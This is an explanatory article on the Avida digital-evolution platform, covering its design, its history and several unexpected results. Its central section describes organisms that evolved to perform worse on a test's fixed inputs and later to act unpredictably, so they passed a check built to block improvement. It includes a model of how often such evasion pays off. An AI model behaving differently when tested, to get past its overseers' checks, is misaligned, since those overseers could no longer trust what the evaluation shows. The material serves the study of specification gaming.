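# Avida and the Surprising Outcomes of Digital Evolution

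## How Avida works

Avida is free software for running evolution experiments on computer programs that copy themselves. Each program, or digital organism, runs on its own simulated processor, makes copies with occasional random errors, and competes with its neighbours for room and processor time. Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built the first version at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Ofria and Wilke (2004) gave the standard account of the platform in *Avida*, published in the journal Artificial Life. Biologists use Avida partly because it is fast. In a later book chapter, also titled *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke estimated that a desktop computer can take 10,000 organisms through 20,000 generations in a day, while a similar experiment with bacteria took over a decade.

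People concerned with AI mostly know Avida for the experiment that closes the 2004 paper, in which the organisms evolved in a way that hid their fitness from a test meant to stop them adapting. Since 2018, writers on AI safety have often retold the story to illustrate specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated measure of success without doing what its designer wanted. In many evolutionary programs that measure is a fitness function, an explicit score the experimenter uses to decide which candidates reproduce. Avida normally has no such score. An organism reproduces by running its own copying code, and its fitness is the rate at which it does so. The experimenter can reward some behaviours but does not choose which organisms reproduce.

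### From Core World to Avida

This approach began with Core War, a game in which players write short programs that compete for control of a simulated computer memory. In 1990 Steen Rasmussen noticed that the most successful programs were those that replicated themselves. He built a variant, Core World, whose copy command sometimes wrote a random instruction instead of the right one, so programs could mutate as they replicated. The programs soon copied code into one another until none could replicate.

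A year later Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, avoided that collapse with his system Tierra. A Tierra program had to allocate memory before it could write there, so a stray copy command could no longer destroy a neighbour. When the memory filled up, Tierra removed the oldest programs to make room. Ray started Tierra with an 80-line ancestor. Selection favoured only fast replication, so genomes (the programs' lists of instructions) grew shorter, because short ones took less time to copy. Some lineages then lost essential parts of their copying code and reproduced by running that code in neighbours that still had it. Ray called them parasites. Hosts evolved resistance, parasites evolved ways round it, and then "hyperparasites" evolved, which used the parasites' processor time to copy their own genomes. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues,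 2013) calls the parasites "cheaters" instead and counts this as the first ecological interaction to evolve in artificial-life software.

Adami, a physicist, began working with Tierra in 1992. He wanted the programs to evolve arithmetic without his prescribing a method, so he decided to reward results with extra processor time. His *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* (January 1994) describes experiments in which an organism lost 50 instructions' worth of time if it lacked the commands to read two numbers and write one. It gained 40 for echoing an input and 100 for writing the sum of two inputs. In one typical run, the first big gain came from faster copying. After about 80 million executed instructions, mutants that copied two instructions on each pass of their copying loop took over, which roughly halved the time to produce an offspring. Echoing spread at 340 million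 instructions and addition at 453 million. Soon after echoing had evolved, Adami examined the whole population's outputs and found organisms that subtracted the inputs, added all three of them, or subtracted the number 4. These unrewarded computations had arisen by accident, and the bonus for addition selected one kind of accident from among them.

Some of the successful organisms added numbers in ways that were harder to explain. Adami told Carl Zimmer for a 2005 Discover article that some of the methods were obvious but others "seemed completely insane". The article dates this work to the late 1990s, but the first addition experiments must have been earlier, because Adami had published on them by early 1994.

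In Tierra, all programs shared one memory and one queue for removal, so an improvement anywhere could quickly displace variants everywhere, and a uniform population could stay stuck for a long time. Adami and Brown described a different design in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, published in May 1994, and thanked Ofria for his part in it. Avida placed each organism on a square of a grid, and a birth affected only the surrounding squares. Improvements therefore spread slowly enough for different lineages to coexist. Adami and Brown used Avida to evolve organisms that could add, in 640 runs with 400 or 1,600 organisms each. At low mutation rates, the larger populations succeeded more often. At very high mutation rates, many populations shortened their genomes before evolving addition, because a short genome is less likely to suffer harmful mutations.

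### The virtual machine and its first program

An Avida organism consists of a genome and the virtual hardware that executes it. The hardware has three registers, AX, BX and CX, each holding one 32-bit number. Two stacks provide more storage, but only one is active at a time. An input buffer supplies numbers from the environment, and an output buffer receives results. The genome is held in circular memory, so after the last instruction, execution continues with the first.

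Four pointers, called heads, mark positions in this memory. The instruction head marks the instruction the processor is executing. The read head marks the instruction to copy, and the write head marks where the copy goes. The flow control head marks a destination for jumps.

The default language has 26 instructions, and none of them takes an argument in the usual way. Three of them, nop-A, nop-B and nop-C, do nothing when executed alone but modify the instruction before them. For example, inc adds one to BX, but inc followed by nop-A adds one to AX. The nops also serve as labels. An instruction that needs a location reads the nops after it as a template and searches the genome for the complementary template, where A pairs with B, B with C, and C with A. Because a program finds locations by pattern, it still works after a mutation shifts its code by a line, which would leave fixed addresses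 pointing to the wrong place. Every instruction is also legal in every position, so a random change always produces a program that runs, though often a useless one. In most programming languages, such a change produces code that won't run.

Evolution in Avida starts from a program written by a person. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025), a review, groups Avida with Tierra among the systems that typically begin with hand-crafted replicators and do not have to produce the first one. The default ancestor in the 2004 paper has 15 instructions and can only copy itself.

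| Lines | Instructions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h-alloc | Adds free memory after the end of the genome |
| 2–4 | h-search, nop-C, nop-A | Finds the complementary template on lines 14–15 and sets the flow control head just past it, where the free memory begins |
| 5–6 | mov-head, nop-C | Moves the write head to that point |
| 7 | h-search | Having no template, sets the flow control head on line 8, the start of the copying loop |
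| 8 | h-copy | Copies one instruction from the read head to the write head and advances both |
| 9–11 | if-label, nop-C, nop-A | Skips line 12 unless the last two instructions copied were nop-A and nop-B |
| 12 | h-divide | Splits off the copy as a new organism |
| 13 | mov-head | Sends execution back to line 8 |
| 14–15 | nop-A, nop-B | Mark the end of the genome |

The loop runs 15 times, once for each instruction. On the last pass, it copies the closing nop-B, the test on line 9 succeeds, and the organism divides. Avida then clears the parent's registers and stacks and returns its heads to the start, so parent and offspring both begin as new organisms.

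### Where variation comes from

Most variation comes from the h-copy command. With a probability that the experimenter sets, it writes a random instruction instead of the one at the read head. For example, *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) used an error rate of one in a thousand with genomes of 100 instructions, an average of one mutation per ten offspring. Avida can also insert or delete an instruction when an organism divides. Point mutations, or "cosmic rays", change instructions in organisms that are already running, so programs that take longer to run are more exposed to them. According to Adami and Brown, more than 90% of mutations produce a non-viable genome.

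Implicit mutations happen when the parent's copying routine is faulty. The routine may skip a stretch of the genome, copy one twice, or leave the read or write head in the wrong place at division. The offspring then differs from its parent even if every h-copy worked. Experimenters can't set a rate for implicit mutations, but if they want full control over variation, they can have Avida discard any offspring whose difference from its parent comes from such a fault and will always recur.

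### Space, time and fitness

An Avida world has a fixed number of cells, each holding at most one organism. The cells are arranged either in a grid, where each has eight neighbours, or as a fully mixed population, where every cell neighbours every other. A newborn organism takes a cell in its parent's neighbourhood and kills any organism already there, which is the only way organisms die in the default set-up. The experimenter chooses whether the newborn replaces a random neighbour or the oldest one. Under random replacement, about half of all organisms die before producing any offspring.

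Since space is limited, the organisms that copy themselves fastest tend to fill it. Avida lets the experimenter influence their speed through merit, a number that sets how fast an organism's processor runs relative to the others. An organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same period. Because the scheduler divides a limited supply of processor time, raising one organism's merit slows the others.

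The other quantity that counts is gestation time, the number of instructions that an organism executes to produce one offspring. If its processor runs at a speed proportional to its merit, and each offspring costs it one gestation time, then

fitness = merit ÷ gestation time.

Adami had already derived the same ratio for Tierra, as the time allotted to an organism in each round divided by its gestation time.

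In a hypothetical example, an organism executes 200 instructions to reproduce. A mutant performs a task (a computation that Avida rewards) that multiplies its merit by 32, but the extra code lengthens gestation to 220 instructions. The mutant's fitness relative to its parent's is 32 × 200 ÷ 220, or about 29. A different mutant that only made its copying loop more efficient, cutting gestation from 200 instructions to 180, would gain 11% in fitness. A task raises fitness whenever it multiplies merit by more than it multiplies gestation time, which in this example is by a factor of 1.1.

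The researcher's influence is strong but indirect. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* (1999) describes Avida as combining an intrinsic criterion, self-reproduction, with a landscape of rewards that the researcher imposes. Kumawat and colleagues doubled merit for some tasks and multiplied it by 0.8 for others, but they point out that researchers still have to measure an organism's fitness rather than assign it.

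### What Avida checks

The standard environment rewards nine logic operations on the input numbers. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit numbers bit by bit and earns the highest reward. The only logic instruction in the language is NAND, which gives 0 where both input bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. NAND is enough to build all the other operations, but even a plain AND takes at least nine instructions in the right order, according to Kumawat and colleagues.

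Avida detects a task from an organism's output, regardless of the code that produced it. According to *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, 2023), when an organism executes its input-output instruction, Avida compares the number in register BX with the results that the logic operations would give on the two numbers in the input buffer. If the number matches one of these results, the organism has performed the corresponding task. Adami's organisms could therefore add in ways that baffled him and still receive the full bonus. Ofria and Wilke also mention solutions so surprising to a human observer that they seem "almost inspired".

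An organism can also produce a correct output by a method that does not always work. Adami argued that his organisms had acquired the concept of addition, not just one instance of it, because he could change the input numbers at any time. For some organisms, however, the tasks they perform depend on the numbers they receive. Ortega and colleagues ran one genome from their database in 1,000 environments that differed only in their random numbers. In six of the first eight, it performed the same set of tasks. In another it performed a different set, and in the eighth it performed none.

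### Rules against degenerate strategies

If only outputs count, an organism might prosper in a way that defeats the purpose of the experiment. Several of Avida's rules are meant to prevent this, and the most important concerns when rewards take effect. Avida sets an organism's merit at the start of a gestation cycle and holds it constant until the organism divides. The bonuses from that cycle then take effect for both parent and offspring. Ofria and Wilke give two reasons for this timing. An organism born with a slow processor might never execute enough instructions to perform its first task. And if rewards took effect immediately, mutants that performed tasks but never divided could take all the processor time and stop the population from replicating.

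An organism divides by executing the h-divide command, which fails if the organism has not allocated memory, if parent or offspring would have fewer than ten instructions, or if the offspring's size is outside the limits the experimenter has set. It also fails unless the parent has executed enough of its own genome and copied enough into the offspring's memory. The 2004 paper gives the required fraction as half in its main text but 70% in its appendix. The book chapter also gives half.

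The requirement to execute most of the genome has a forerunner in Adami's work on Tierra. A program that skips most of its code reproduces sooner, but new abilities would have to arise in the code it skips. Adami therefore tied part of each organism's time allowance to the proportion of its code it could execute.

Caps on rewards limit how much organisms can gain by repeating a task. Adami and Brown gave 7 units of time for each read or write command, 30 for each echo and 100 for each sum, but rewarded only the first three of each kind. In Adami's run with Tierra, the late gains came mostly from organisms that had spliced in more copies of the echoing and adding code until they reached the maximum bonus. Avida's default environment rewards each task only once.

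By default, organisms also cannot read or write each other's genomes, which rules out parasites like those that arose in Tierra. Researchers can enable parasites by switching on an instruction that injects code into a host.

These rules apply to organisms in the population. Avida can also run an organism alone in a test environment, a separate copy of the virtual hardware, to measure its merit, gestation time and fitness.

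### Who maintains and uses it now

After his doctorate, Ofria moved to Michigan State University, where his Digital Evolution Laboratory still develops and maintains Avida. In August 2026 his home page, *Dr. Charles Ofria*, listed Avida among the laboratory's programs and stated that it is used for research and teaching at hundreds of universities. There is also a classroom version, Avida-ED. The core program seems to change little, however. In March 2026 Wikipedia's *Avida (software)* still gave version 2.14.0, from February 2014, as the latest stable release, and the installation guide in the laboratory's *Avida* repository dates from 2011. Ofria's home page also lists newer frameworks, including MABE 2.0, a modular system for building evolutionary software.

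Miguel Fortuna's group at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) in Seville also develops Avida and keeps its own branch of the code. According to CSIC's *Avida* page, the group has extended it to study hosts and parasites that evolve together, and partners that benefit each other. It also maintains the database that Ortega and colleagues describe, which holds the genomes and tasks of more than a million digital organisms. Both the page and the paper describe Avida as the most widely used platform of its kind, which may well be true but is the judgement of people who develop it.

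Researchers still use Avida. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) used it for replay experiments, which rerun evolution from saved points in a population's past to find out when a later trait became likely. Kumawat and colleagues followed populations of up to 22,500 organisms for about 30,000 generations while the rewarded tasks changed. When two sets of rewards alternated about every 30 generations, the typical evolved genome was within one or two mutations of more than 45,000 mutants that were fully adapted to the other set. In a constant environment, the typical number was one or none.

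## Organisms that hid their fitness from a test

Avida has to run an organism's genome as a program to measure its fitness, which depends on the tasks the organism performs and how many instructions it needs to reproduce. In the population, this takes a full gestation cycle, and many organisms die before completing one. Researchers who need a measurement sooner, or who want to measure a genome that never existed in the population, can run the genome in Avida's test environment. Ofria used this environment when he tried to stop a population from adapting.

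### The test environment

In the test environment, Avida executes one organism's genome until it produces a viable offspring, and calculates the organism's fitness from that run. The test does not affect the population. Researchers mostly use the test environment after an experiment has ended. For example, they can make every possible single-instruction change to a genome and test each mutant. With an instruction set of 26, a genome of 100 instructions has 2,500 such mutants. Researchers can also run tests while a population is evolving, as Ofria did, although testing every new mutant slows the experiment.

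Some programs never produce an offspring, and Avida has no sure way of identifying them. This is an instance of the halting problem. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. A program that has executed 10,000 instructions without dividing might divide on the next one or run forever. Avida therefore sets a time limit and treats any organism that exceeds it as dead. If organisms in the population die at a certain age, Ofria and Wilke recommend in their book chapter using that age as the limit, because an organism that needed longer would die in the population before reproducing.

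Faulty copying code can also make an offspring differ from its parent, which is called an implicit mutation. When this happens, Avida runs the offspring, and then the offspring's offspring, to look for a program that copies itself exactly or a cycle of programs that produce one another. By default, it tries three levels of offspring before treating the original organism as non-viable.

The test environment holds only one organism, so it can't reproduce interactions such as parasitism. It also handles limited resources poorly. In some experiments the reward for a task shrinks as more organisms perform it, and the test does not properly reflect how much of each resource is left. Ofria and Wilke still found that test environments work "remarkably well in most circumstances". Their list of problems does not include the input numbers, which can also differ between the test and the population,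 and which turned out to be the important difference in Ofria's experiment.

### Blocking every improvement

Ofria wanted a population that could not adapt. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes his method. He set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant in the test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, Avida killed it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population. Harmful mutations could still arise, and selection could still remove them, but the test was supposed to block any improvement.

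"You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation," Ofria told Discover. Replication rates did stay level for a time, but then they began to rise again.

The test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, whereas organisms in the population received random ones. The organisms had evolved code that made them perform worse when they received the test's numbers, so they appeared no fitter than their parents and Avida did not kill them. In the population, they received other numbers, performed their tasks and replicated faster than their parents had.

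Even an organism that failed to reproduce in the test stayed in the population, because the rule removed only mutants that were fitter than their parents. Ofria could have removed these organisms too, but that would have missed organisms that still reproduced in the test, but more slowly. Most mutations in Avida are harmful, so removing them would also have produced a very different kind of evolution from the one he was trying to study.

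### How selection produced the response

The organisms did not need to know they were being tested. To see why, suppose a parent has a fitness of 1 in both the test and the population, and performing a new task would double its fitness. Four of its mutants might fare as follows.

| Mutant | Fitness in the test | Fitness in the population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs the task on all inputs | 2 | 2 | Avida kills it |
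| Performs the task except on the test's inputs | 1 | 2 | Survives the test and tends to spread |
| Performs the task, but cannot reproduce on the test's inputs | 0 | 2 | Survives the test and tends to spread |
| Has damaged copying code | 0.5 | 0.5 | Survives the test and tends to die out |

Mutation produces all four kinds of mutant regardless of the test. The test then removes the first, which is normally the best because it works on every input. Only the second and third then have an advantage in the population. Their offspring inherit both the new task and the failure on the test's numbers. After enough generations, most of the population may carry both, although no organism aimed to deceive the test.

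Such mutants are not especially strange, because an organism can easily have a method that works on most inputs and fails on a few, as the genome that Ortega and colleagues tested shows. Selection ordinarily favours more reliable methods, but Ofria's rule favoured methods that were unreliable on one set of numbers, because it killed the organisms whose improvements showed up on those numbers.

An organism that fails the task only on the test's exact numbers also loses almost no reward in the population. Each input is a 32-bit number with about four billion possible values, so the organism will hardly ever receive the same set there. A cruder response would lose more reward but could still be an advantage. Suppose that a mutant skips the task whenever its first input is odd, and that the first number in the test is odd. The mutant would miss the reward about half the time in the population,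 but it would pass every test and still outperform its parent on average.

Once organisms had stopped reproducing in the test, the rule may have helped preserve that behaviour. Suppose Avida compared each mutant's test result with its parent's. If the parent had scored zero, any mutant that resumed reproducing in the test would look fitter, and Avida would kill it. A mutant that also scored zero would pass, even if it replicated faster than its parent in the population.

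### Passing the test by chance

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as those in the population, so organisms could no longer respond to a fixed set of numbers. According to Lehman and colleagues, this helped but did not stop the adaptation. The organisms now performed rewarded tasks only some of the time. If an organism happened not to perform a task during its test, it passed and could earn the reward later in the population.

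Apart from copying errors, an Avida processor executes its instructions predictably, so the organisms probably got their randomness from the inputs. For example, a program that performs a task only when its first number is larger than its second does so about half the time. Unlike the earlier organisms, it behaves the same way in the test and in the population. It benefits because one run is too small a sample to show its average behavior.

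A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, shows the trade-off. Suppose that a mutant performs a new task with probability *p* each time it runs, and that Avida kills it if it performs the task in the test. Its chance of passing is 1 − *p*. If it passes, its average gain in the population is proportional to *p*. Its expected gain is therefore proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*).

This product is zero for a mutant that never performs the task, because it gains nothing, and for one that always performs it, because it never passes the test. The product peaks at 0.25 when *p* = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. In Lehman and colleagues' example, the organism also performs a task half the time, which gives it a 50% chance of passing the test.

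The organisms may not have settled at one half. The model assumes one test followed by one period of growth, but Avida tested organisms only when they mutated. A mutant that passed once could leave many unmutated descendants that were never tested, and each generation of them would benefit from the task. Suppose that performing the task doubles an organism's rate of reproduction. After ten generations without further mutations, a line with *p* = 0.5 would have grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, relative to its parent's line. Multiplying by its 50% chance of passing gives an expected value of 29. A line with *p* = 0.8 has only a 20% chance of passing, but it would grow by a factor of about 357, for an expected value of 71. Frequent mutations would bring more tests and reduce the advantage of a higher *p*.

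Testing each mutant several times would have made evasion harder, but mutants that performed the task rarely enough could still have passed. If Avida ran *n* independent tests and killed any mutant that performed the task in any of them, the expected gain in the simple model would be proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is largest when *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). With ten tests, the best *p* is about 0.09, and the maximum expected gain is roughly a seventh of that with one test.

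### Measuring fitness in the population

Measuring an organism's fitness in the population, instead of predicting it, solved the problem. Avida's STERILIZE_BENEFICIAL option compares the fitness an offspring achieves with the fitness its parent achieved. If the offspring did better, Avida prevents it from reproducing.

Neither evasion works against this rule. An organism that does badly only on particular test inputs gains nothing, because there is no separate test. An organism that performs a task occasionally can survive while the task brings no reward, but when the reward raises its fitness above its parent's, Avida blocks its reproduction. An organism can escape the rule only by being no fitter than its parent, which is the outcome Ofria wanted.

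Lehman and colleagues give a slightly different account of the solution, in which Ofria tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. The two descriptions largely agree. If no organism that reproduces is fitter than its parent, none is fitter than any earlier ancestor either. Whether Avida kills an organism or sterilises it also makes little difference to evolution, because the organism leaves no descendants in either case.

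This method detects a fitter mutant later than the test environment, which could identify it before it entered the population. With STERILIZE_BENEFICIAL, the mutant has to live in the population until Avida can measure its fitness, and until then it takes up a cell and processor time that other organisms could have used. The population will therefore always contain some improved organisms, although they cannot pass their improvements on.

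Any rule that stops offspring fitter than their parents from reproducing also blocks recovery from harmful mutations. Suppose an organism is born with a mutation that halves its fitness, and a mutation in its offspring repairs the damage. The offspring is no fitter than its grandparent, but it is fitter than its parent, so Avida prevents it from reproducing. Fitness therefore cannot rise within any one line, and the population can maintain its average only if undamaged lines replace damaged ones.

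### How the accounts differ

In three early or first-hand accounts of the experiment, Ofria tried to block beneficial mutations, and organisms got around the test by responding to its inputs. The accounts differ on why he ran the experiment and what the organisms did in the test.

| Account | Purpose of the experiment | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The 2004 Avida paper | To have a population that could not adapt | Organisms performed worse |
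| Discover, 2005 | To see what would happen if organisms could not adapt | Organisms stopped processing numbers |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | To separate robustness to mutations from the benefits of performing tasks | Organisms stopped replicating |

The purposes may be compatible. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A lineage can do well at those rates by replicating quickly or because mutations do less damage to its offspring. Preventing any increase in replication rates would have let him study the reduced damage separately. The 2004 paper may have described the method without giving the reason for it.

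The 2018 account connects the experiment to a study published in 2001 and known as "survival of the flattest", but this connection is less clear. Ofria and Wilke summarise that study in their book chapter without mentioning any attempt to block beneficial mutations. The experiment may have been a preliminary or side project that was left out of the paper, or the connection may be a mistake made many years later. The sources don't settle this, and they don't say when the experiment took place, only that Ofria had described it by 2004.

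The difference in behaviour matters more for understanding what evolved. An organism that stops processing numbers loses its rewards but can keep copying itself, so it would look slower in the test, as in the 2004 account. An organism that stops replicating must also interrupt its copying code. Ofria used the phrase "Let's play dead" in his comments to Discover, but the article had just described organisms that stopped processing numbers, and he may have meant only that. Lehman and colleagues say explicitly that the organisms appeared not to replicate at all.

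Both kinds of organism would have passed Ofria's test, and different lineages could have evolved different responses. The time limit might also explain some of the discrepancy, because an organism that divides too slowly gets the same result as one that never divides, and so would appear dead. But this is only a possible explanation, and the earlier wording better supports the more modest claim that the organisms performed worse.

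Ofria co-wrote the 2004 paper and the 2018 collection, and gave Discover its quotations. He was well placed to know what happened, but the three accounts don't independently confirm one another. The Discover article also ends the story after the first evasion, so it is not evidence for the second evasion or the solution. Ofria and Wilke's book chapter, which reuses parts of the 2004 paper, omits the experiment and illustrates the same warning about unintended results with a different example.

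None of these accounts gives the number of runs Ofria carried out, the number in which the organisms evaded the test, a graph of replication rates over time, or the code that evolved. Without the code, no one can check whether the organisms identified the test's numbers precisely, reacted to some cruder feature of them, or used a method that happened to fail on them. It is also impossible to tell how readily either evasion evolves. No fuller record of the experiment, or attempt to repeat it, seems to have been published.

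The most similar published experiments blocked other kinds of mutations. In *Digital Evolution*, a PLoS Biology news feature (O'Neill 2003), the microbiologist Richard Lenski of Michigan State University described testing every mutation before it entered a population and allowing or disallowing it according to its effect on fitness. He wanted to find out how much neutral and harmful mutations contribute to long-term adaptation. Ofria and Wilke mention a similar experiment that reversed all neutral mutations but no others.

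O'Neill reports no evasion in Lenski's experiment, and there is less reason to expect it there. If Avida blocks harmful mutations but allows beneficial ones, an organism gains nothing by looking worse in the test than it is, and it might lose a useful mutation. Ofria's organisms could benefit from a poor result because his rule removed the mutants that selection would otherwise have favoured.

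## Other unexpected results in Avida

Ofria's organisms got past a test that he had added to Avida for one experiment. Some of the other surprises came from mistakes in Avida's own code. Others were sound solutions that nobody had thought of, or revealed something about how evolution works.

### Bugs in the early versions

Undergraduates helped Adami write the early code, and it contained errors. He told O'Neill that the team would run the program overnight and find "weird things" the next morning. Evolution had gone in a strange direction "because some bug dictated it". He said the hard part of the next five years was getting to know the system well enough to prevent this.

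Adami gave no examples, so it isn't clear what the organisms gained from these bugs. But a bug that gave some organisms extra processor time would have had the same effect as a deliberate reward. In such cases the organisms are exploiting a flaw, and the remedy is to correct the code. These cases are also why Avida researchers examine evolved genomes line by line when a result looks odd.

### Doubled genomes

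According to Lehman and colleagues, peer reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction noticed that some of its data fell into two distinct groups. The researchers then found that the groups differed mainly in genome size. One had genomes of about 50 instructions, like the ancestor, and the other had genomes about twice as long. The researchers knew that duplication was possible in theory, but not how or why it had produced such a sharp jump.

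The cause was a mutation in the copying loop. The ancestor checks for the end of its genome after every instruction it copies. If a mutation adds a second copy instruction, the organism copies two instructions for every check. This speeds up copying and does no harm in a genome with an even number of instructions, because one of the checks still comes right after the last instruction. In a genome with an odd number, the check misses the end. With 51 instructions, it works out like this:

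| Instructions copied so far | Last two lines copied | Does the check find the end? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 and 50 | No, one line is still to come |
| 52 | 51 and 1 | No, copying has already started again |
| 100 | 48 and 49 | No |
| 102 | 50 and 51 | Yes |

The organism therefore copies its whole genome twice before it divides. Avida's size limit allows this because, by default, an offspring can be up to twice as long as its parent.

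The genome doubling in Avida was an accident of how a hand-written loop detects its own end, and it resembles the whole-genome duplications that occur in nature. The organisms did not break a rule or collect an undeserved reward.

A longer genome can also help later evolution, because mutations can change the spare code without damaging anything the organism needs. In *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms*, Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2016) traced the ancestry of evolved organisms and found that an insertion had occurred within the previous 20 ancestors in 87% of the cases where a new trait appeared, and a deletion in 60%. This is only indirect evidence about doubling, since they counted insertions of every size.

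### EQU and the steps towards it

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how complex features evolve. Darwin had argued that complex organs evolve through many intermediate stages, which may serve other purposes. Supporters of intelligent design hold that some features could not have evolved piece by piece. The fossil record rarely preserves every stage, but Avida can record every ancestor of an organism.

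The complex feature in this experiment was EQU, which needs at least five NAND operations. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. They started 50 populations, each with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could replicate but not perform any tasks. The ancestor's genome had 50 instructions, 35 of them filler. Avida multiplied an organism's merit by 2 for each of the two simplest tasks, by 4, 8 and 16 for successive pairs of harder ones, and by 32 for EQU. Each population evolved for roughly 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's generation time.

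EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved, although these populations produced more genomes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The researchers had expected EQU to be much rarer without rewards for simpler tasks. They also withdrew the reward for one or two simpler tasks at a time, testing ten populations under each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once under every combination. So the organisms needed some useful simpler tasks to build on, but none of those tasks was essential.

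The harmful mutations were more surprising. In one population that the researchers analysed in detail, the line leading to EQU included 18 mutational steps that lowered fitness. Most had small effects, but one destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU and destroyed another task, AND. Counting only the task rewards, losing NAND divided merit by 2, losing AND divided it by 4, and gaining EQU multiplied it by 32, for a net fourfold gain. When the researchers reversed the mutation that had destroyed NAND in the first organism to perform EQU, the organism could no longer perform EQU.

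In five of the 23 populations, a harmful mutation came immediately before EQU, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation. At least in Avida, then, a lineage can reach a complex function through a harmful mutation if the next useful one arrives before selection removes the lineage.

Lehman and colleagues report that the solutions used between 17 and 43 instructions. The lowest count is an underestimate, so it doesn't show that evolution beat the 19-instruction human program. The researchers counted instructions by disabling them one at a time, and the genome with the lowest count contained some redundant code. Disabling one copy of a redundant instruction has no effect, so the count left out such instructions.

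### The size of the rewards

Critics have objected that Avida's rewards are far larger than the benefits of most mutations in nature. An organism that performs all nine tasks multiplies its merit by about 34 million. In 30 runs with Avida's default settings, the critics found that average fitness rose about 20-million-fold in 10,000 generations. In a laboratory experiment, the growth rate of *E. coli* rose by about 48% over the same number of generations.

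The critics then gave all nine tasks the same reward and varied its size, with 20 populations at each reward level. They counted a task as evolved if at least half of the organisms performed it at the end. When the reward raised fitness by 7.5% or less, no task evolved. At 25%, an average of 5.8 tasks did. The critics estimated that a reward of about 20% was needed for half the tasks to evolve, and concluded that the default rewards had severely limited Avida's relevance to biology. They still considered Avida a valid platform for some biological questions.

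The mutation rate may explain part of this threshold. The critics used Avida's default of 0.0075 errors per copied instruction, three times the rate in the EQU experiment. At the default rate, about 7% of offspring would have a copying error in a task that depends on ten instructions, which would cancel nearly all the benefit of a 7.5% reward. At the lower rate, the figure would be about 2.5%, so smaller rewards might be enough.

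Avida's developers do not seem to have replied directly. Lenski and colleagues had already answered a related charge, that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a feature that could be built from simpler useful ones, by writing that this "is precisely what evolutionary theory requires". That is a good defence of rewarding intermediate steps, but it does not justify the size of the rewards, which mattered. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU would have lowered fitness if EQU had earned nothing, mostly because it damaged other abilities. If every task had earned the same reward, an organism that gained EQU and lost AND would have been no better off.

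The objection therefore weakens any claim about how quickly or how often complex features evolve in nature. It is a weaker argument against the claim that they can evolve from simpler ones. The critics' own results fit that claim, since neither EQU nor XOR, the next hardest task, appeared in any of their 20 runs without rewards.

### Counting steps

An organism that learned the length of a trail is a clearer example of an unexpected solution. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (2013), Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues studied how memory evolves. They gave each organism its own grid with a winding trail of food, and added instructions for moving, turning and sensing the current cell. The sensor returned 0 for food, 2 for a right turn, 4 for a left turn and −1 for an empty cell off the trail. Each new cell on the trail doubled an organism's bonus, and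 each step off the trail cancelled one doubling.

No cue marked the end of the trail. An organism could apparently find the end only by stepping past it, so the researchers thought the best possible strategy was to take one wrong step and stop. Organisms in other populations did this. But in one of the 50 populations, which evolved for about 11,200 generations, an organism completed its right-turn trails without a wrong step.

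It did this with a loop of 16 instructions. Each pass begins with a right turn. The organism then reads the cell and skips the number of instructions that the sensor returns. On plain food it skips none, so it executes a left turn that cancels the right turn and continues straight ahead. On a right-turn cue it skips the left turn, so it remains turned to the right. Either way, it then takes a step and adds one to a counter, which starts at 1. The loop ends when the counter reaches 128, after 127 steps.

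The number 128 came from an instruction in the loop that stores its own position in the genome, which was line 128. Around generation 9,625, a mutation had inserted an instruction earlier in the genome and moved this one down from line 127. By chance, both of the right-turn trails in the experiment had 127 steps after their third turn.

The organism turned round at the end of the trail and walked back along it while it finished reproducing, although Lehman and colleagues write that it stopped exactly at the end. Avida did not penalise these extra steps because they were on food. On left-turn trails, the organism still took one step too many.

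Grabowski and colleagues also tested the organism on trails that its ancestors had never met. When they extended a familiar right-turn trail, it turned back before the new end. On an unfamiliar right-turn trail, it walked the whole way but never left the loop, so it could not reproduce. On an unfamiliar left-turn trail, it went wrong at the first turn. The step counter was a valid solution to the task and used no bug, but it relied on a regularity the researchers had not meant to include. There were only four trails, and the organism's genome in effect encoded the length of two of them. Ofria's organisms had a similar opportunity because their test inputs were repeated.

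### Survival of the flattest

Wilke, Ofria and three colleagues showed in 2001 that the organism with the highest fitness can lose a competition when mutations are frequent. According to Caltech's announcement of the study, the researchers evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from a different ancestor, and gave one population in each pair a mutation rate four times as high as the other's. In 12 pairs, the main organism from the low-mutation population replicated at least 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then had these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster organism won at low mutation rates but lost at high ones.

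The slower organisms won because mutations harmed them less. Biologists often picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which neighbouring points are genomes one mutation apart. The fast organisms were on narrow peaks, where most mutations sharply reduced fitness, while the slow ones were on lower, flatter ground.

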